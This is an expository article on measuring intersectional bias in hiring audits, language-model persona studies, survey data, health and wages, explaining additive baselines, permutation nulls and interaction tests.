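By late 2026, DCWP had a new commissioner, more staff and money, and a new research and analytics division. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the automated employment decision tools they use. The City Council held a hearing on AI in October 2026, and *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026) lists ten proposals before the Council. Stricter enforcement could make more audits public, but it would not by itself make their figures more informative.

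### What an audit can tell a person in several groups

A disabled Black woman over 60 can look up the impact ratio for Black women, which combines women of all ages, with and without disabilities. The law does not require auditors to examine age, disability or religion, and Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the required categories. A tool could reject every disabled applicant over 60 without any sign of it in the published ratios.

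Adding attributes would quickly produce groups small enough for the auditor to leave out under the 2% rule. Two age bands and a yes-or-no disability attribute would turn the 14 combinations into 56, with an average share of 1.8%. If applicants were spread evenly, the auditor could leave out all 56. Employers would also need to collect age and disability information from applicants, because DCWP does not allow auditors to infer demographics.

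For the combinations that audits cover, DCWP has set no specific requirement for statistical significance, and the rules do not require margins of error. A reader can calculate rough margins if the summary gives the number of applicants, or apply one of the tests suited to small groups.

The required calculations also treat each combination separately. In the city's larger example, the tool selected 43.9% of all Native American or Alaska Native applicants, and women's selection rate was 0.99 times the overall rate. If these effects multiply, the expected rate for Native American or Alaska Native women is 43.4%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.83 instead of 0.79. Shrinkage would combine this prediction with the women's observed rate, and would probably give most of the weight to the prediction because there were only 17 women in the group. An auditor may add such an estimate, since the required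 calculations are only a minimum.

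## Testing language models with randomly assigned identities

New York's auditors have to work with whoever applied for a job, but an auditor of a language model can write the test cases and decide how many describe a disabled woman over 60. If the auditor assigns each attribute independently of the others, independent membership holds by design. The auditor can then test whether the effects are separate.

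Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, built such a test from 10,000 invented Indian people and gave it to 14 language models. They also showed that a rule many audits use to identify intersectional bias mostly detects separate biases that add together.

### Ten thousand invented people

Each invented person, or *persona*, has one value of each of six attributes. Quotas make the values of every attribute except religion equally common.

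| Attribute | Values | Number of values | Personas per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | Man, woman, transgender person | 3 | 3,333 |
| Age | Child to senior citizen | 5 | 2,000 |
| Sexual orientation | Heterosexual, gay, lesbian, queer | 4 | 2,500 |
| Socioeconomic status | Poor working class to ultra rich | 6 | 1,667 |
| Caste and community | Brahmin, Dalit, Maratha and others | 31 | 323 |
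| Religion | Buddhist, Christian, Hindu, Jain, Muslim, Sikh | 6 | Varies |

Rahul and colleagues assigned every attribute independently except religion, which they chose from the religions in which the persona's caste occurs. This avoided implausible people, such as a Brahmin Muslim, but it means researchers cannot fully separate the effects of some castes from those of some religions.

Each persona appears in a short everyday scene, such as a crowd waiting for a ferry, with one sentence for each attribute. The model then rates the persona on 82 questionnaire items, one per prompt. Of these, 67 concern personality ("This person is the life of the party") and 15 concern symptoms of anxiety and depression. Rahul and colleagues tested 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, Phi and Qwen families, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

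The six attributes give 971 pairs of values, such as "woman and Muslim". Rahul and colleagues left out the 186 pairs of a caste and a religion, and another 47 pairs of a caste and a class that had fewer than 50 personas each, leaving 738. They did not test combinations of all six attributes. There are 13,680 of these even after excluding the implausible ones, which is more than the number of personas.

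### A rule that addition alone satisfies

Many audits of language models call a combination of identities intersectional when it fares worse than each of its parts. Rahul and colleagues call this rule the *single-attribute baseline*. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety than a reference group, and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the two effects simply add, a Muslim woman is 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression. By Pythagoras' theorem, her ratings are √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference. That is further than 3 or 4, so an audit using this rule would report an intersectional effect even though the two effects only add.

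The earlier hiring example had a single outcome, and adding the effects of age and disability gave a lower expected selection rate for people in both groups than for people in only one. This happens whenever two penalties are added.

Rahul and colleagues prove exactly when addition satisfies the rule. Let u and v be the shifts that two identities produce, each a list of changes in the ratings. The squared length of the combined shift is |u|² + |v|² + 2u·v, so it exceeds the longer of the two shifts whenever

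u·v > −½ × (the smaller of |u|² and |v|²).

When two shifts of equal length are less than 120 degrees apart, the rule flags additive effects. It stops doing so only when the two identities partly offset each other.

When two identities shift a rating in opposite directions, the rule can miss a real interaction. Suppose being a woman raises a rating by 3 points and being Muslim lowers it by 4. Adding the two effects puts Muslim women 1 point below the reference. If an interaction lowers their rating by another 2 points, they are 3 points below the reference. Muslims in general are 4 points below it, so Muslim women are still closer and the rule does not detect the interaction.

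Audits usually add a significance test, but Rahul and colleagues found that the usual tests don't isolate intersectional bias. In a typical version, the auditor shuffles the identities among the personas many times and checks whether the real result is more extreme than the shuffled ones. Shuffling removes the effect of every identity, so the test can only show that identity matters in some way, and two separate biases that just add together can easily produce a significant result.

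The rule is still useful for checking whether people in the overlap are treated worse than people in either group, but it wrongly counts such a result as evidence of an interaction.

### Distance from the additive prediction

Rahul and colleagues' alternative, an additive screen, starts with a linear regression on all the personas. Each value of each attribute has its own coefficient, and there are no interaction terms:

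predicted ratings = constant + gender + age + orientation + class + religion + caste.

For each persona, the auditor subtracts the prediction from the model's ratings. The *additive residual distance* of a pair of values is the length of the average difference among the personas who have both. It is zero, apart from noise, if the effects of the two values simply add. Rahul and colleagues calculated it both from the separate items and from nine trait scores that summarise them.

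The regression includes all six attributes even though each test concerns only two. If the Muslim women in the sample happened to be poorer than average, the effect of poverty would appear as an interaction in a regression on gender and religion alone.

The direction of an interaction has a large effect on the single-attribute rule but none on the residual distance. In the example of the Muslim woman, addition puts her ratings 5 points from the reference, 1 point further than the larger single effect. Suppose an interaction moves her ratings by 1.5 points, which makes the residual distance 1.5 whatever the direction. If it moves them further along the same line, they are 6.5 points from the reference, and the gap over the larger single effect grows from 1 point to 2.5. If it moves them at a right angle to that line, they are 5.2 points from the reference, and the gap grows only to 1.2.

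### A null that keeps each attribute's effect

To decide whether a distance is larger than chance would produce, Rahul and colleagues use a *Freedman–Lane null*, named after the two statisticians who proposed the approach. It creates artificial datasets in which every attribute keeps its own effect but no two attributes interact. The procedure has four steps:

1. Keep each persona's predicted ratings. Flip the sign of the persona's residual (the actual ratings minus the prediction) at random, and add it back.
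2. Repeat this 2,000 times. Each time, refit the regression and recalculate the distance for all 738 pairs.
3. Convert every distance into a standard score, using the average and spread of that pair's distances, so that small and large subgroups are comparable.
4. Record the highest score in each artificial dataset. A pair is significant if its real score is above 95% of these maxima.

The flips work because an interaction shifts the ratings of everyone in a subgroup in the same direction. About 833 personas share any given gender and orientation. If an interaction raises all their ratings by 1.5 points, flipping the signs at random leaves about half of the ratings 1.5 points higher and the rest 1.5 points lower, so the average shift shrinks to about 0.05 points.

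The last step controls the family-wise error rate in the same way as An and Kim's bootstrap for exam questions. The screen assumes that the residuals of different personas are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

### Testing the screen on data with known interactions

Nobody knows which interactions exist in a real model's answers, so Rahul and colleagues built artificial data from the answers of three models. They kept the effect of each attribute, removed all interactions, and planted interactions of known size in some of the datasets. The table shows the results for trait scores. The false flags come from 150 datasets with no planted interactions.

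| Method | False flags per dataset | Datasets with any false flag | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute rule, identities shuffled | 66.1 | 100% | 48% |
| Single-attribute rule, Freedman–Lane null | 0.03 | 2.7% | 32% |
| Additive screen | 0.09 | 8.7% | 84% |

The rule's false flags thus come from the shuffling, and replacing the null removes nearly all of them. The additive screen produced a false alarm in 8.7% of datasets, above the intended 5%, but in a larger set of checks the rate was between 2.6% and 7.0%.

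The repaired rule still missed two thirds of the planted interactions. The direction of the interaction explains much of the difference between the rule and the screen. When Rahul and colleagues planted a moderate interaction along the same line as the existing shift, the rule found it 43% of the time and the screen 38%. When they planted the same interaction at a right angle to the shift, the rule never found it and the screen found it 53% of the time. They argue that right angles are the typical case, because most directions are nearly perpendicular to the shift when there are many ratings. An audit of one outcome, such as callbacks, has no right angles, so it would gain less from the screen.

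The 84% is also optimistic. As Rahul and colleagues acknowledge, the planted interactions copied ones the screen had already found in real answers, so they were of a kind it detects well.

An older method, which fits a separate regression for each trait score with an interaction term and standard errors that allow for uneven noise, performed nearly as well as the screen. It found 76% of the planted interactions and had a similar false alarm rate. When an interaction affected only one of the 82 items, regressions on each item found it 97% of the time, compared with 53% for the screen, which dilutes a change in one item across all of them. But about half of the interactions flagged by the item regressions were false.

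### Rounding creates interactions

All methods did worse when Rahul and colleagues rounded the artificial ratings to whole numbers, as on a real questionnaire. Suppose a persona's underlying score is 2.2 and two identities each add 0.2. Either identity alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. Rounding therefore creates an interaction in the answers, even though the identities' effects simply add in the underlying score.

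The next table shows the results for rounded answers. The planted interactions were twice as large as in the previous table, and they were in five randomly chosen pairs.

| Method | Datasets with any false flag | Planted interactions found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive screen | 20% | 78% | 72% |
| Single-attribute rule, Freedman–Lane null | 5% | 69% | 98% |
| MAIHDA | 97% | 76% | 28% |
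| Regression on each item | 99% | 59% | 20% |
| PERMANOVA | 73% | 73% | 2% |

MAIHDA, the multilevel model that shrinks each subgroup towards its additive prediction, found almost as many interactions as the screen but raised far more false alarms, partly because it is not designed to control the family-wise error rate across pairs. PERMANOVA tests a pair of attributes as a whole, such as gender and orientation, so it cannot identify which combination of values interacts. Both are slow to run, so their results come from only 30 datasets.

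The repaired single-attribute rule found nearly as many of these large interactions as the screen did, and almost all its flags were correct. But when the interactions were half the size, it found only 5% of them, compared with 30% for the screen.

The 20% false alarm rate comes from lenient scoring, which doesn't count flags on pairs where rounding alone creates a detectable interaction, about three per dataset. If every flag counts as false, the rate is 40%, which is also the figure that Rahul and colleagues' published plan for the study implies. When they kept the rounded noise but made the average answers exactly additive, the rate returned to about 5%, which suggests that the problem is the answer scale rather than the statistics.

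Real models answer in whole numbers, so the results for rounded data are the ones that apply to the audit. Some of the pairs the audit flagged may reflect the questionnaire's format rather than the identities.

### What the audit found

On trait scores, the screen flagged an average of 22 of the 738 pairs in each open model, or 3.0%. The single-attribute rule with shuffled identities flagged 52, or 7.1%, and only about nine pairs were flagged by both methods. On the separate items, the screen flagged 55 pairs. Most pairs of identities therefore had no detectable effect beyond the sum of their separate effects.

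A third of the flags on trait scores were for combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation, which make up less than 2% of the pairs tested. The table shows how many of the 13 open models the screen flagged for each combination.

| | Heterosexual | Gay | Lesbian | Queer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 11 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Woman | 7 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Transgender person | 13 | 10 | 6 | 13 |

One unusual combination affects the predictions for the others, so these are not 12 separate findings. Suppose that all 12 combinations are equally common, and that the effects of gender and sexuality add up for every combination except queer transgender personas, who are 12 points above the sum. The regression attributes part of this difference to being queer and part to being transgender. It leaves residuals of 6 points for queer transgender personas, −3 for queer men and queer women, −2 for the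 other transgender personas and 1 for everyone else.

The results partly fit this pattern. When Rahul and colleagues added a separate term for queer transgender personas, the result for queer men remained significant in only four of the 12 models. The results for the other transgender combinations persisted, so more than one combination has an effect that differs from the sum of its separate identity effects.

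The models gave queer transgender personas higher ratings for extraversion and lower ratings for anxiety than the two labels predict. The differences are small. In a typical model, the anxiety score was 0.28 points lower than predicted on a scale from 0 to 21.

Rahul and colleagues repeated the audit with five of the models on 5,000 new personas. About half of the flagged pairs were significant again, including nearly all the results for the three most consistent combinations: transgender and queer, transgender and heterosexual, and man and queer. The new sample was half the size of the first, so it would also have missed some real interactions.

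The direction of the effects was less stable than where they appeared. Under the original wording, the anxiety rating for queer transgender personas was lower than predicted in seven of the 12 models in this check. The same was true in five models under one rewording of the prompts and in one model under another. An auditor who used a single wording could easily have concluded that the two identities offset each other, even though another wording would not have supported that conclusion.

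### Changing two labels in the same persona

When an attribute has many values, random assignment gives an auditor little data on each one. There are 186 combinations of caste and class, so each has about 54 personas, compared with 833 for each combination of gender and orientation. Sampling errors in the average ratings for caste and class combinations are therefore about four times as large.

Rahul and colleagues tested a few such pairs with *counterfactual quartets*, which are four versions of one persona that differ only in two labels. For caste and class, the versions are a rich Brahmin, a rich Dalit, a poor working-class Brahmin and a poor working-class Dalit. The interaction is

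(poor Dalit − poor Brahmin) − (rich Dalit − rich Brahmin),

which is the additive interaction from VanderWeele and Knol, calculated within one persona. The scene and the other four attributes are the same in all four versions, so they cannot explain the result.

| Labels changed | Median size of the interaction | Open models in which it exceeded the last row |
|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 of 13 |
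| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 of 13 |
| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 of 13 |
| Adult to senior citizen, middle to upper middle class | 0.47 | – |

The last row is a yardstick. It changes each attribute by one small step, so Rahul and colleagues expected little interaction there.

The first row confirms a result from the main audit, while the result in the third row is new. The models rated poor working-class Dalits as more conscientious, less extraverted and less neurotic than the separate effects of the two labels predict. The main audit had flagged this combination in only two of the 13 models, and only on the separate items. The main audit's failure to find a caste interaction in most models was therefore weak evidence that none existed.

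Quartets are much more sensitive than the main audit, but the auditor has to choose which labels to change. This makes them better for testing a suspicion about a particular combination than for searching through hundreds.

### Ratings of people who do not exist

Rahul and colleagues made group memberships independent, so their personas do not resemble India's population. The personas include as many ultra-rich people as middle-class ones, for example. The audit can therefore measure how a model responds to a combination of labels, but not how many people that response affects.

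Assigning identity attributes independently also produces contradictory personas, such as a man described as lesbian, and sensitive ones, such as a child with a stated sexual orientation. When the screen flags a contradictory persona, the model may only have reacted to the contradiction. The screen flagged lesbian men in nine open models, but the three combinations it flagged most consistently are not contradictory.

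Whether an interaction in these ratings harms anyone depends on how the ratings are used. A higher rating for conscientiousness might help a job applicant, while a lower rating for anxiety might lead a medical chatbot to overlook a patient's symptoms. A model can also treat people unfairly without any interaction. If it heavily penalised both Dalits and poor people, and the penalties added together, the screen would not flag poor Dalits, although they would receive both penalties.

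### Audits without an additive baseline

Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, came closer to measuring how models treat people. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, to explain maths and science problems to students whose profiles gave their caste or race, income, college, disability and other attributes. They calculated the reading level of each explanation with standard readability formulas. The explanations for the most privileged and most marginalised profiles differed by up to 2.55 grade levels, although the prompts contained nothing about the students' performance.

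Gupta and colleagues conclude that the biases "compound non-additively" because the combined gaps are larger than any single attribute predicts. This is the single-attribute rule, and Rahul and colleagues list the study among the audits that use it. The study's main text compares groups with t-tests but neither calculates an additive prediction nor tests for interaction. For example, low-income students at a state college received explanations 1.15 grade levels simpler than those given to high-income students at an elite Indian Institute of Technology (IIT), but separate gaps of, say, 0.6 for college and 0.55 for income would add up to the same figure.

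Other evidence in the study has the same weakness. As Gupta and colleagues added gender, income and caste to the profiles, the variance of the reading levels rose from 3.77 to 5.31. But the variance would rise even without any interaction if each attribute shifted the reading level by its own fixed amount, independently of the others, because each new attribute would add its own variance.

The closest they come to testing an interaction is a comparison of the penalty for disability within India's official caste categories:

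| Caste category | Reduction in grade level for disabled students |
|---|---|
| General (no reserved places) | 0.74 |
| Other Backward Classes | 0.68 |
| Scheduled Castes | 0.54 |
| Scheduled Tribes | 1.06 |

The penalty is largest for Scheduled Tribes, but it is smaller for Scheduled Castes and Other Backward Classes than for the General category. If caste and disability consistently amplified each other, the General category would have the smallest penalty. Gupta and colleagues tested whether each penalty differs from zero, but to establish an interaction they would have needed to test whether the penalties differ from one another.

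The combinations are also hard to compare because few profiles share each one. The main sample has 100 of the 5,184 possible Indian profiles. On average, about ten would combine an IIT with a high income, and about nine a state college with a low income. Those two groups may also differ by chance in disability or language of schooling, though Rahul and colleagues' regression would account for these differences.

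*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) introduces a benchmark that adds a second identity to test cases about one identity and measures how the score changes. For one version of Claude, adding "White" to cases about gender lowered the score by 0.118, and adding "Black" raised it by 0.170. Rahul and colleagues note that this approach, too, lacks an additive baseline. Part of each change may be an effect the added word would have in any test case.

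Quartets of student profiles that differ only in income and disability could show whether the two effects interact. An auditor would check whether the reduction for both together exceeds the sum of the two separate reductions. A disabled student with a low income gets the same simplified explanation either way, but the result affects how a developer should repair the model. If the reductions add, the developer can remove them one attribute at a time. If they interact, correcting the model's average response to income and to disability could still leave a gap for disabled students with low incomes.

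## Whether the effects of identities add up in survey data

Audits with invented personas measure how a model reacts to labels, so we need data on real people who belong to several groups to learn whether the effects of their identities add up. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, compared the survey answers of Americans in hundreds of subgroups with the answers language models gave when imitating them. The real subgroups' opinions were close to the sum of the separate effects of their identities. The models mostly answered as if each person had only one identity.

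The real answers come from 15 waves, dating from 2017 to 2021, of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a standing panel of US adults. Each wave has 2,524 to 10,221 respondents and 67 to 128 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as crime, religion and the economy. Rennard and Xypolopoulos divided the respondents by age, gender, race, income, education, religion and political party. They kept every group or combination with at least 20 respondents, which gave 31 single groups, 405 pairs such as Black Republicans, and 1,355 combinations of three.

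Eight language models then received the same descriptions. For each question, a model had to divide 1,000 imaginary members of the subgroup among the possible answers. The two newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were run on only two of the waves.

### The sum of two tilts against one

A group's *tilt* is the difference between its answers and the whole population's. One question asked how much people worried about paying their bills:

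| | A lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 34% | 40% | 26% |
| People earning $100,000 or more | 12% | 43% | 45% |
| Tilt, in percentage points | −22 | +3 | +19 |

The size of this tilt is 22 points, because 22% of high earners would have to change their answers to match the population.

If the effects of identities add up, the tilt of people in two groups is the sum of the two groups' tilts. Suppose that on a question with three answers, group A's tilt is −10, 0 and +10, and group B's is 0, −10 and +10. The sum, −10, −10 and +20, is the predicted tilt of people in both groups. If their actual tilt is −9, −8 and +17, the sum is closer to it than either group's tilt alone.

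Rennard and Xypolopoulos made this comparison for every pair with at least 100 respondents to a question. They scored each prediction by its *cosine similarity* to the real tilt. This score is 1 when two tilts have the same pattern, even if their sizes differ. In the example, the sum scores above 0.99, group A's tilt scores 0.88 and group B's scores 0.85. The sum wins a comparison only if it scores higher than both single tilts.

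### Why perfect addition wins only half the contests

Even if opinions added up perfectly, the sum of two identities' tilts would often fit the data less closely than one of the tilts alone. When one identity matters much more than the other, its tilt has nearly the same pattern as the sum, so which fits better depends on sampling noise. The sum is also compared with two separate tilts, which gives two chances for one of them to fit better because of noise.

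To see how often this happens, Rennard and Xypolopoulos created artificial subgroups whose true answers were exactly additive, then drew as many random respondents as each real subgroup had. The sum won 49.3% of these comparisons. Among real subgroups, it won 44.4% of 236,752 comparisons, which is 90% of the rate for the artificial subgroups.

They attribute the remaining gap to noise. Their simulation added noise to the subgroup's answers but not to the two single tilts, which could explain some of the gap. But noise should matter less in larger subgroups, and the gap hardly shrinks there. Among subgroups with at least 200 respondents, the share of contests won would be 52.5% if the effects added perfectly, but it was 47.8% in the real data. So the effects may also depart slightly from addition.

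The contest can also miss moderate interactions. If people in both groups had a tilt of −6, −11 and +17 in the example above, the sum would be wrong by 4 points on the first answer but would still win.

As a second, more direct measure, Rennard and Xypolopoulos calculated, for each pair and question, the weights on the two groups' tilts that best reproduce the pair's tilt. The tilt of −9, −8 and +17, for example, is 0.9 times group A's plus 0.8 times group B's. Both weights would be 1 if the tilts added perfectly, and they would be 1 and 0 if the subgroup resembled only one of its groups. The median weight in the real data was 0.95 on each identity, so the typical pair is close to additive. Individual pairs varied widely, partly because of noise, and some may not be close to additive.

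The tilts of pairs are also about as large as addition predicts. After a correction for noise, the average squared distance between a pair's answers and the population's was 0.0147, which is 0.0008 less than the prediction. Large interactions in random directions would have pushed it above the prediction. The average squared distance was 0.0082 for single groups and 0.0204 for combinations of three, so after taking square roots, combinations of three were about 1.6 times as far from the population as single groups.

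An auditor can estimate a small subgroup's answers by adding the tilts of the larger groups it belongs to. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos added the real tilts of two groups, the prediction differed from the recorded answers of people in both groups by 6.2 points on average, about as close as sampling noise allows. Those people also count toward each group's tilt, which makes the prediction look more accurate than it is. But the method also worked when the researchers estimated the tilts from half of the respondents and tested the prediction on the other half. The average error was 10.6 points, while two random halves of the same subgroup differed by 13.4.

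### How the models handled two identities

The models often misjudged single groups. On the question about bills, GPT-4o-mini gave high earners two and a half times their actual tilt. On a question about job worries, Hispanic respondents had a tilt of 23 points, but the model gave them none.

In the contest used for the real subgroups, the sum of GPT-4o-mini's tilts won only 9.3% of the time. If the tilts had added perfectly, their sum would have won 29.7% of the time. This ceiling is lower than the one for people because the model's answers varied more between runs, relative to the size of its tilts.

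The main test of the models uses their errors, the differences between simulated and real answers. In 75.3% to 81.2% of cases, depending on the model, the error for one identity explained the error for a pair of identities better than the sum of the errors for both identities did. A model that uses both identities should combine their errors. For example, if it exaggerates how religious Republicans are and how worried Hispanic people are, it should make both mistakes about Hispanic Republicans.

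These percentages also need a yardstick. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured the models' random variation by running one wave four times, and added it to two kinds of artificial errors. When the errors were exact sums, a single identity still won 40.3% of contests. When they came from one identity alone, it won 84.3%. The *collapse index* places a model between these endpoints, with 0 for perfect addition and 1 for keeping only one identity. For GPT-4o-mini, which had a rate of 78.4%, it is

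(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87.

With endpoints based on each model's own random variation, the eight models scored between 0.83 and 0.95 on the index. Giving one identity far more weight than the other also produces a high score, so a score of 0.87 does not mean that a model ignores one identity completely in 87% of cases.

This version of the test is slightly biased against addition because the models also misjudge the average American. That mistake is part of every group's error, so adding two groups' errors counts it twice. Correcting for this left the index between 0.80 and 0.95. Telling two of the models to combine both identities did not help either, and one of them then relied on a single identity more often.

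Race and religion had the strongest influence on real opinions, but the models dropped them most often. When paired with a competing identity, religion shaped a model's tilt 35% of the time and race 39%, compared with 63% for age. This mainly affected minorities. GPT-4o-mini kept Black, Hispanic, Asian, Jewish and atheist identities 19 to 23 points less often than their influence on real opinions justified, and kept White identity 16 points more often.

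### Why simulated respondents cannot fill the gaps

A single wave of the panel contains only about thirty Black Republicans. If a researcher used a model to generate a thousand more, the generated answers would mostly reflect one of the two identities, including the model's errors about that identity. Generating more respondents reduces random variation but does not correct these errors.

GPT-4o-mini's answers for pairs of groups were off by 23.8 points on average. Adding the model's own single-group tilts did not fix this, as the error was then 24.7 points, but adding the real groups' tilts reduced it to 6.2. Someone with survey data on Black people and on Republicans can therefore estimate the opinions of Black Republicans more accurately by adding the two groups' tilts than by asking the model.

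Rennard and Xypolopoulos recommend multilevel regression and post-stratification for small subgroups. This method fits a shrinkage model to data from real respondents, then weights the model's predictions by each subgroup's share of the population.

### From opinions to other outcomes

Even if the effects of identities on people's opinions add up, their effects on how people are treated may not. For example, an employer could reject disabled women in particular. The survey result covers only multiple-choice questions asked in one country and one language from 2017 to 2021, and the analysis was exploratory and not preregistered. The comparison between tilts excluded pairs with fewer than 100 respondents, so it provides little evidence about the rarest pairs.

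The result also doesn't show that adding is better than multiplying. Most tilts were only 4 to 9 points, and the two rules give nearly the same answer for effects that small. If 40% of everyone agrees with a statement, but only 36% of one group and 34% of another do, addition predicts 30% for people in both groups and multiplication predicts 30.6%. The choice of rule matters for hiring penalties, which can be much larger.

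A group's average can also match the additive prediction when the averages of its subgroups do not. Suppose young Black women are 5 points above the additive prediction and an equal number of older Black women are 5 points below it. The average for all Black women then matches the prediction exactly.

### How much addition explains in health

Health researchers measure how far the effects of identities add up using MAIHDA's proportional change in variance, the share of the differences between subgroups that additive effects explain. *Clarifications on the Intersectional MAIHDA Approach* (Evans, Borrell and colleagues, 2024) reports that this share is usually above 80% and often above 90%. *The relationship and heterogeneity of family participation and social participation* gives a median of 93% for earlier health-related studies.

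Interactions can be large even when the share is high. *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity* divided 452,339 British adults into 320 subgroups by income, neighbourhood deprivation, sex, ethnicity and age. The last column of the table shows the standard deviation of the interactions as an approximate percentage of the measure.

| Measure | Share of all variation that lies between subgroups | Share of that explained by additive effects | Typical size of an interaction |
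|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 6.5% | 73.5% | 2.2% |
| Fat mass index | 25.2% | 96.5% | 3.9% |
| Waist-to-height ratio | 9.1% | 78.0% | 1.9% |

Fat mass index has the largest interactions, even though it looks the most additive. Men's fat mass index is almost a third lower than women's, and this difference accounts for so much of the variation between subgroups that the interactions are only a small share of it. An auditor who wants to know how wrong an additive prediction could be for a particular subgroup therefore needs the size of the interactions as well as the additive share.

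The interactions in this study also had a pattern. Affluent white women did better than additive effects alone would predict and deprived Black women did worse, while the reverse was true for men. Evans and colleagues therefore advise against predicting a subgroup's average from additive effects alone. Even an exact average would be a poor guide to one person's body mass index, since 93.5% of the variation was between people in the same subgroup.

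Additivity also depends on how researchers define the groups. Lam, Koay and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional relationships between age, sex, ethnicity, nationality and experience of racism*, analysed a British survey in which 14,043 people reported whether they had ever experienced racism. This outcome is closer to a measure of how people are treated than opinions or body weight are. Additive effects on the log-odds scale explained 92.8% of the differences between subgroups when the analysis used 21 ethnic categories, but 77.0% when it used five broad ones.

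Broad categories can create interactions by mixing people with different experiences. In the five-category version, "White" includes White British people as well as Gypsies and Travellers, whose odds of reporting racism were 19 times as high. If the mix differs between age groups or nationalities, the effect of being white will appear to depend on age or nationality. Finer categories avoid this but leave fewer people in each subgroup. In the finer version, 56% of subgroups had more than ten members, compared with 79% in the broader one.

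### Pay gaps that add up to too much or too little

The evidence on American pay fits addition less well. *Is There Intersectional Labor Market Discrimination?* (McLaughlin and Neumark, 2025) examined wage penalties by gender, race, ethnicity, sexual orientation and disability. Most of its results pointed to combined penalties smaller than the sum of the separate ones, and it found little or no evidence of the larger penalties that theories of compounding disadvantage predict.

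Earlier studies had reported an extra penalty for Black women. Schulz, Agoha and colleagues (2026), in *Excessive white male privilege biases the measurement of intersectional wage discrimination*, trace the disagreement to the choice of comparison group. These invented hourly wages show how it arises:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | $40 | $32 |
| Black | $30 | $28 |

Black women earn $12 less than white men. White men earn $8 more than white women and $10 more than Black men. Adding these two gaps gives an expected gap of $18, so Black women earn $6 more than expected. The earlier studies instead started from Black women, who earn $2 less than Black men and $4 less than white women. Those gaps add up to $6, so the remaining $6 looks like an extra penalty for Black women.

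Both calculations describe the same interaction. Schulz and colleagues interpret it as a premium that only white men receive, and they find this pattern in US wages throughout the period they studied. The pattern also appears in figures that an earlier study adjusted for characteristics such as age, education and occupation. We cannot tell from wages alone whether white men receive a premium or Black women a penalty, because either description fits all four averages. But an auditor who measured the race and gender gaps from white men's pay and added them would overestimate how far Black women's pay falls below white men's.
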